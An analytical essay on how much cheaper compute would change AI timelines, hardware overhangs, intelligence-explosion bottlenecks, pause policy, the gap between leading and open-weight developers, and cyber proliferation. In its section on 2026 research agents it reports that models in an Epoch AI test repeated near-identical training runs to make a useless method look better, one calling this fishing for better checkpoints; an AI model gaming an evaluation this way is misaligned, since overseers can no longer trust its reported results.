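The hardest assumption to check is that the number of researchers does not limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which progress in algorithms depends on both compute and researchers, using an estimate that gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes their forecast of a slowdown. Including researchers matters more for a sudden surplus. If compute rises tenfold and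 the number of researchers doesn't change, algorithms end up only about twice as efficient as they would have been, and the total gain falls from 13 months to between eight and nine.

AI that can do research would change the estimate again, because a company could use cheap compute to run more copies of it. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 which suggests that AI may already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A surplus would then speed up research in a way the model leaves out, and could bring progress forward by considerably more than a year. But if AI doubled the pace of progress even without the surplus, each doubling of the time horizon would take half as long, and the 13 months would shrink to six or seven.

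## What spare compute would do to the speed of the transition

Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company with spare chips can run many copies of it to develop the next AI. Cheap compute therefore affects both when AI reaches human level and how fast it improves afterward. There is some tradeoff between the two, because developers who use cheap compute to reach human level sooner have less to spare at that point.

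### Why a late arrival could be a sudden one

In the 1980s and 1990s, several well-known AI researchers and commentators predicted that computers as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap and that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) asked what would happen if software was the harder part. "Singularity" is an older name for the point when AI starts to improve itself very quickly. The argument is easiest to follow in Sandberg's 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*.

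If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, researchers will know how to build it before anyone can afford to run it. The first such system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can pay for. They cannot run a second copy until they get more hardware, so at first AI will improve only about as fast as hardware does.

If software is the limit, computers will be powerful enough to run human-level AI years before anyone knows how to write it, and they will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. When somebody finds the method, there will be a large surplus of computing power, called a hardware overhang, and whoever owns that hardware can immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones.

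Sandberg concluded that an early transition would probably be gradual and a late one sudden. He saw some evidence that software was limiting progress. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved comparably. He thought this was because some research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

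### How many copies could run at once

Suppose a project has a fixed budget that buys 49% more computing each year. If hardware is the limit, the project can run one copy of the AI on the first day and about three copies three years later. If the software arrives ten years after the hardware was good enough, the same budget pays for 54 copies on the first day.

The 2010 argument assumes that the main constraint is the compute needed to run the AI. For today's models, training takes far more compute than running. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasting, estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs for training but can run on about 8. By that estimate, the chips that trained it could have run about 1,250 copies.

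Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 100,000 H100s and that running each copy takes three, roughly the number implied by Davidson's estimate for a human brain. The training chips could then run about 33,000 copies as soon as training ended.

| What limits the first human-level AI | Copies on the first day | If compute had become ten times cheaper years before |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to run it | 1 | 1, but 5.8 years earlier |
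| Software, ten years late | 54 | 540, on the same date |
| Hardware to train it | 33,000 | 33,000, but 5.8 years earlier |
| Software, ten years late, with training chips available | 1.8 million | 18 million, on the same date |

When hardware is the limit, a surplus makes the AI arrive earlier with the same number of copies, whereas when software is the limit, it only multiplies the copies. If the price of computing fell just as the AI arrived, the date would not change, but there would be ten times as many copies in every row, provided there was enough electricity to run them.

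### Can the transition be late and smooth?

Sandberg's conclusion depends on hardware continuing to improve until human-level AI arrives. If chips stopped getting much better, or if training took close to the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for repeating evolution, a lack of computing power could delay human-level AI. In that case, no surplus would have built up by the time it arrived.

Another assumption in the argument is that human-level AI will be a single discovery. In practice, companies use each partial advance on whatever chips they have. If the missing abilities arrive one at a time, research will already have sped up before the last one contributes.

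Sandberg's explanation for why AI might arrive late also makes a sudden transition less likely. If AI comes late because insights and experiments have to follow one another, a million copies of an AI would be slowed by the same constraint. They might think much faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next.

However, an early transition looks less gentle than it did in 2010, because even a developer with no hardware to spare could run tens of thousands of copies of its model on the chips that trained it. I would not rely much on the date alone to predict the transition's speed.

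A late, smooth transition is therefore more plausible than Sandberg suggested. A sudden transition is still possible if all other progress depends on one missing idea, and surplus computing power would make it more dangerous. Sandberg warned that developers would have little time to make the resulting AI safe and strong reasons to cut corners to be first.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

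A million AI researchers would be much less useful if they had no chips on which to test their ideas. Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula for how two inputs combine:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is compute for experiments, and *L* is research labor by people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α reflects how much compute matters now, and ρ measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other.

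If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The pace cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/\rho}K$, however many researchers there are. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

Epoch AI has argued that limited compute would soon stop AI research from speeding itself up. It based this on an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out the ceilings that different values of ρ imply when α is 0.5. A software intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. The last column adds a tenfold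 compute surplus.

| ρ | σ | Fastest possible pace with today's compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's | 20 times |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 6 times | 57 times |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 32 times | 320 times |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1,024 times | 10,240 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

If ρ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, is −0.4, ten times the compute with the same researchers makes progress only 2.4 times as fast. Unlimited AI researchers would make progress at most 6 times as fast with today's compute, and at most 57 times as fast with ten times the compute. A surplus would therefore speed up research far more if it arrived when AI could already do most of the research.

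### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute per employee rises by a larger factor than the relative price of compute falls, the company is treating compute and employees as substitutes.

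Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about 2.6%, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

The second version assumes that research requires experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. As training runs grow, each experiment needs more compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

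In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, research by AI can keep accelerating on fixed hardware as long as new ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion by themselves.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence on how fast ideas get harder to find. It measures this with *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate if *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, so diminishing returns alone would probably not prevent an explosion. According to the review, the evidence on compute is mixed because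 nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Neither estimate of σ is very reliable. They are based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assume was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio.

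A wrong ratio would have little effect on the first estimate if the ratio never changed. But the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of the number of near-frontier experiments, and a constant ratio means that this number never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The second version also implies, oddly, that if a company made its training runs and its research budget ten times larger, it could run exactly as many near-frontier experiments as before. Cheap compute would speed up the search for better algorithms only if the company's training runs grew less than its research budget.

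### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually limit research by AI, but he expects this to happen late. He thinks the estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide, partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

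Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of those experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

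That seems to me his best argument, though it is not decisive. Over the same period, the number of researchers grew and they learned more about small-scale experiments, which could have hidden the effect of fewer large experiments.

He also argues, mostly from judgment, that it is implausible that unlimited, perfectly intelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold with today's chips, because they could stop failing experiments early, choose better ones and improve every piece of software involved. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Forethought gives his tentative estimate of a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

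The ceilings also depend on α, the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5 for simplicity. With ρ at −0.4, raising α to 0.8 would lower the ceiling from 6 to 1.7, while reducing it to 0.2 would raise the ceiling to 56. Equal weights on compute and labor would be quite a coincidence today, given how much faster compute has grown. A conclusion drawn from the formula is therefore more reliable if it holds across several weights.

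Compute is only one possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out how much research a company could do with unlimited compute if AI could do only a share *s* of the tasks:

$$\text{maximum research capacity} = \frac{L}{(1-s)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

*L* is the human workforce, and σ now measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Extra compute can only help so much while some tasks still need people. If σ is 0.5, unlimited compute multiplies research capacity by at most 4 when AI can do half of the tasks, and by at most 100 when it can do 90%.

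Cunningham and colleagues add that compute can become scarce at several points in AI development. A company may have enough chips to run AI researchers but too few for their experiments, or enough for both but too few to train the model they design.

### What AI researchers did with compute in 2026

Companies are already using a lot of compute to do research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

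OpenAI estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If compute were ten times cheaper, the same spending would pay for 57 workdays, but it is unclear whether researchers could use that much agent time well. In September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

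OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. The choice was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents already replace a fair amount of labor.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance is speeding up AI progress. The claim that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of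 the evidence METR found most informative, and the assessment had no control group.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only one task, and success on that task is easy to measure by timing the script.

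Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour. Each had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

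More compute might not have helped much. Both models spent part of their budget repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and a bigger budget would have allowed more of them. Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the published method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, probably mostly because it remembered the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

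*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly identifies creativity and judgment as agents' current weaknesses, and says compute might become a limit once agents overcome them.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, shows what a lot of compute can do. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents solved it in 88 hours by proving that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. One agent working nonstop would need about a century to put in the same 880,000 hours. At least some research can evidently be split among many copies, which weakens Sandberg's point about sequence.

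The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, OpenAI used its compute to develop an idea that people had come up with. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, because a computer can check a proof with little compute. Researchers have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works, and 10,000 agents would all need chips for that.

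### Would a pause build up an overhang?

The speed of AI research became a political issue in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for a slower pace, and that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

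A common objection to a pause is that it would only store up progress. If a rule capped the size of training runs while chips kept getting cheaper, developers could make a huge jump when the rule ended. This would resemble Sandberg's software-limited case, except that a law, rather than a missing idea, would hold developers back.

A two-year cap on training compute would hold back about 25-fold growth. If developers kept buying chips as planned, they could make that entire jump when the cap ended. If their budgets stayed flat because investors lost interest, better chips alone would allow a 2.2-fold jump, equal to about six months of normal growth. Better algorithms would add little to the jump, since developers could already use them under the cap.

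A tenfold surplus that arrived during the pause would raise these figures to 250-fold and 22-fold, or about 3.4 and 1.9 years of normal growth. Much cheaper compute would therefore strengthen the objection.

AI Impacts lists four points on which the matter turns:

- **Whether developers could catch up.** Progress might return to where it would have been, or it might merely resume at its old rate. One test is to ask how much weaker a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018.
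- **How the limit would end.** There is a sudden jump only if developers evade the limit or a government lifts it abruptly, perhaps because a court strikes it down or a rival country pulls ahead.
- **How much AI progress feeds itself.** Better models bring in revenue, investment, talent and research tools. A pause would interrupt all of these, so developers would have less to catch up with.
- **How bad a delayed jump would be.** Two years of progress spread over two years may be safer than two years of waiting followed by the same progress all at once.

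On the first point, AI Impacts suspects the truth is somewhere in the middle. Developers learn from each increase in scale, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier.

AI Impacts has examined whether overhangs occurred in other technologies, but doubts that there is a close parallel to AI. A close parallel would need an input that, like training compute, grew steadily until something outside the field stopped it. In a comment AI Impacts published, a reader suggested that many technologies do not develop an overhang because progress depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. The reader added that AI may be different, because compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

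In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the chips allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models. OpenAI concludes that compute will naturally move to other uses when new controls appear. If the largest training runs were capped, developers would probably move their chips in a similar way, to smaller models, experiments and inference. Those uses would keep earning money and improving algorithms, so developers would be more likely to still have a large stock of chips when the cap ended.

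Supporters of a pause can reply that, without a surplus, even a full catch-up would release only the progress the pause had held back. Safety researchers would have had two more years to study existing models, and governments to prepare. Opponents can answer that safety work is most valuable in the years just before very dangerous AI, because researchers then have more capable models to study, and that a sudden jump would skip many of those models.

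The form of a limit matters at least as much as how long it lasts. A ceiling that rises gradually would avoid most of the jump, and so would a rule that lets developers train larger models once they pass safety tests. Limits on the supply of chips would keep the stockpile from building up. Sandberg considered slowing hardware progress for this reason in 2010, but asked who would want to do it.

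## Which companies and groups would gain

The estimates so far group all AI developers together, but some can spend a hundred times as much as others. A lower price for compute would apply to all of them, and it could help small developers catch up or help large ones pull further ahead.

### A leader and a follower

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, an investment buys operations and the operations buy performance:

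$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here *i* is the money a developer invests in training, $f_h$ converts that money into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance, *p*. Better chips improve $f_h$, and better algorithms improve $f_a$.

Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on a training run and a follower spends $100 million. Both rent H100s at $2 an hour and run them at 35% of peak speed. The price of compute then falls a hundredfold, and neither changes its budget.

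| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's training run | 6×10^27 FLOP | 6×10^29 FLOP |
| Follower's training run | 6×10^25 FLOP | 6×10^27 FLOP |
| Leader's advantage in compute | 100 times | 100 times |
| Leader's exam score | 83% | 96% |
| Follower's exam score | 50% | 83% |

When computing power gets cheaper, the follower can train a model that only the leader could afford before (the access effect), and the leader can train a better model than anyone had (the performance effect). The ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's does not change.

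The exam scores are only an illustration, based on a follower that starts at 50% on MMLU-Pro and an estimate by Mertens and colleagues that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. The gap shrinks from 33 points to 13 because the leader has few questions left to get right.

The model also implies how long the follower has to wait. If the leader's budget is *R* times the follower's, and effective compute per dollar grows by a factor *q* each year, the follower can match a given model after this many years:

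$$\text{wait} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln q}$$

If chips deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year and algorithms improve threefold, *q* is about 4.5, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits 3.1 years. A sudden tenfold surplus would cut that wait by a year and a half for every model the leader has already trained, but the wait for models trained after the price falls would still be 3.1 years. Only a faster yearly improvement would shorten the wait permanently, and the effect would be small. If computation per dollar doubled every year, the follower would still wait 2.6 years.

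### Conditions that change the result

Developers behind the leader catch up when better performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvements have hardly mattered. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. When a task has a ceiling on useful performance, cheaper compute lets more developers reach it and gives the leader no further advantage. Speech transcription may be close to its ceiling, but scientific research has no obvious ceiling.

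Cheaper compute can favor the biggest spenders when a model must pass some threshold before it is useful at all. A chatbot that cannot write coherent sentences, for example, has few customers. The biggest spenders may be the only ones who can afford a new ability when cheaper compute first makes it possible, and they may have the market to themselves until the price falls further.

A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival. Second Thoughts describes how success at OpenAI and Anthropic attracts investment, customers and talented staff, which lead to more success. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers could use its best model, Mythos, for their own work, while outsiders could use it only for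 cybersecurity.

In direct contests, a small advantage can be very valuable, so a lead of 13 points might be worth as much as a lead of 33. A trading firm with a slightly faster system can take most of the profit from a price difference, and a lawyer only needs a better argument than the other side's.

The example also assumes that both developers get the same saving. If the leader alone had a tenfold saving, from its own chips or an unpublished method, its advantage in compute would grow from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Leaders have raised their budgets much faster than others. If the leader's spending rose 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training has, while the follower's stayed flat, the leader would have about 1,200 times the compute after two years. The follower would then wait 4.7 years to match the leader's newest model.

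The result changes most if the leader lets anyone download its model's weights, the parameters of the finished model, because the follower then doesn't have to pay for training. Selling access over the internet also spreads the model's abilities, but the seller can charge for it, watch for misuse and cut customers off.

### Who has the compute now

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were working if the typical delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much of this computing power the five best-equipped developers were using.

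| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

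Together they probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute. Their share was 38% if 16 million chips were running and about 51% if only 12 million were. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% between them. The rest ran many other things, including the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements.

Some of these estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the DeepMind figure is based on an assumed share of 32% to 67% of Google's working chips. The Anthropic figure is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

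The ranking has probably changed since then. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. It also rented a whole data centre from SpaceX.

If a group of developers has a share $s_0$ of the world's compute and expands by a factor $g_d$ a year while the world's total expands by $g_w$, its share after *t* years is

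$$s_t = s_0 \left(\frac{g_d}{g_w}\right)^t$$

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. The example illustrates the effect of a modest difference in growth rates, and the two companies may well run out of money first. If they got that far, they could no longer grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

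A surplus that everyone can buy at the same price does not by itself change developers' shares of computing power. Those shares change if some developers respond by increasing their spending more than others. OpenAI would also get the lower price later than a newcomer with no long contracts, because it reportedly rents most of its compute on them.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A fall in chip prices would reduce the value of the chips they already own but let them buy replacements for less. They could also keep part of the saving as profit if buildings and power remained scarce.

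### The largest AI workforce

When a model's weights are published, users avoid the cost of training it but still have to pay to run it. Suppose the leader and the follower have the same human-level AI, each copy needs three H100s, and each company spends its budget from the earlier example on running copies for a year. At $2 an hour per H100, the leader can run about 190,000 copies and the follower about 1,900.

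After a hundredfold fall in price, the follower could run 190,000 copies and the leader 19 million. The follower would gain more in one sense, because 190,000 AI workers could probably do everything a medium-sized company needs, while the leader might struggle to find useful work for 19 million. But the leader would have a large advantage in any task where more attempts or workers bring better results. It could test more research ideas, search more software for security holes or try more strategies against a competitor. If it also kept its best model to itself, its workers would be better too.

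A shortage of electricity could narrow this gap. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. If the saving came from cheaper chips that used as much power as an H100, the leader would need 83 gigawatts to run its 19 million copies, almost three times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw. The follower would need 0.8 gigawatts. If the follower got all the power it needed and the leader got only a tenth, the leader's advantage would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold.

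That assumes the follower could get its share of electricity and finished buildings, but large developers can usually outbid small ones for both. If the saving came from better algorithms instead, neither company would need more power and the ratio would stay at 100.

### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

The time a downloadable model takes to match the best closed one is a practical measure of the access effect. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score on a general index to the release of an open-weight model with the same score. The newest open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. The best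 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other studies use different tests. Epoch AI has its own general index, while Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have never been public. The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Barry estimates it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

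| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, at release | 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on a general index, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
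| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that the shorter estimates somewhat understate the lag. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and Second Thoughts reports that Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in actual use. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. For ordinary work, the lag seems to be about four to ten months.

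That is much less than the three years a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait. If effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference and a nine-month lag to a roughly eightfold one. The companies behind the best open-weight models must therefore have much more than a hundredth of the leaders' effective compute, or ways to catch up that the simple model leaves out. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese developers are learning a lot from American models, by using them to generate training data or by concentrating on what has already worked. In that case, the Chinese developers would slow down if the leaders did, and the leaders' advantage in compute would give them a shorter lead than the simple model predicts.

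Models that run on home hardware are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top-of-the-range gaming card could run models about as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The main constraint is memory. Even in a 4-bit format, a card with 32 gigabytes could hold only about a fiftieth of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People at home therefore depend on developers making small models more capable. A surplus of training compute would help, because a developer could train a small model for longer or train it on a much larger model's outputs. Cheaper processors would help home users much less if memory didn't also become cheaper.

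### Does cheap compute spread power or widen the lead?

The experience of 2024 and 2025 supports both answers. Over those two years, the computing power that a dollar of chips bought roughly doubled, yet the five largest owners increased their share of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry as a whole. Cheaper chips did not by themselves spread the ownership or use of compute. But open-weight models stayed within months of the frontier, so anyone willing to wait could have most of what the leaders had.

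One reason to expect cheap compute to spread power is that customers can already get capable open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. If open models stay this close, the leading companies will struggle to charge much more than the cost of computing, and most of the savings from cheaper compute will go to customers. Individuals and small research groups also have more varied interests than large companies, so they may find uses that the leaders would have ignored.

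The best AI has been getting more expensive. Second Thoughts describes a writer who pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each. The writer expects that in a year the same abilities will cost $20 a month, but that getting the newest ones will cost more than $200. Some engineers already spend hundreds of dollars a day. Cheaper compute would let these users run more agents, but it might not narrow the gap between them and companies that can run thousands.

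How much the lead matters depends on what people use AI for. A hospital that wants help with its records gains from a better model even if a larger company has an even better one. For uses like this, which probably cover most of the economy, a surplus would spread the benefits widely. The lead matters much more to developers racing to build the next model. If AI doubled the pace of AI research, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace, so an open-weight model that was still six months behind the frontier would be further behind in ability than before.

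A surplus is therefore likely to give almost everyone better AI, while a few companies keep or extend their lead. Smaller companies would do better if the saving came from a published algorithm and developers kept releasing their weights. The leaders would do better if they kept the method secret, or if their extra compute let AI take over more of their own research. Even if training cost a tenth as much, Moonshot or Amazon could stop releasing the weights of their best models, and the rest of the world would then depend on whoever else could afford to train one.

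### Dangerous abilities and the time to prepare

The same process spreads abilities that can do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The largest developers are likely to encounter these abilities first because they train the most capable models. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the time before smaller groups can reproduce such an ability the "critical period." During this period, the few companies that know about the danger can help others prepare. By the time it ends, those companies may have already found a more dangerous ability.

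In hacking, the critical period lasts around half a year. AISI found that it shortened from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in July 2026, and its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that it has since stayed about the same. The date when an ability reaches downloadable models matters because nobody can recall those models, and users can often remove their safeguards.

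A sudden surplus could shorten this period for the most capable models that exist today. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a six-month lag corresponds to a fourfold difference in effective compute. A tenfold saving would more than make up that difference, so a developer that knew how to use the extra chips could immediately start training a model to match the best closed one. Defenders would have only the few months that training and testing take. The leaders would also have used the saving to develop later abilities, so for those the critical period would probably return to roughly its present length.

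Cheaper compute would also make cyberattacks cheaper. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Professional criminals can already afford that, so a fall to $100 would matter mostly to people who want to attack many programs at once. It would also help defenders, who have to check many programs.

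How much harm this causes is still unclear. In April 2026, some commentators warned that it would be a disaster if criminals obtained a model like Claude Mythos. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and that little had visibly changed. A wave of serious security flaws, known as Black October, then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and so far companies have mostly managed to repair their systems, though the people who respond to attacks are under strain. That is decent evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but it covers only a few months, and later models will be more capable.

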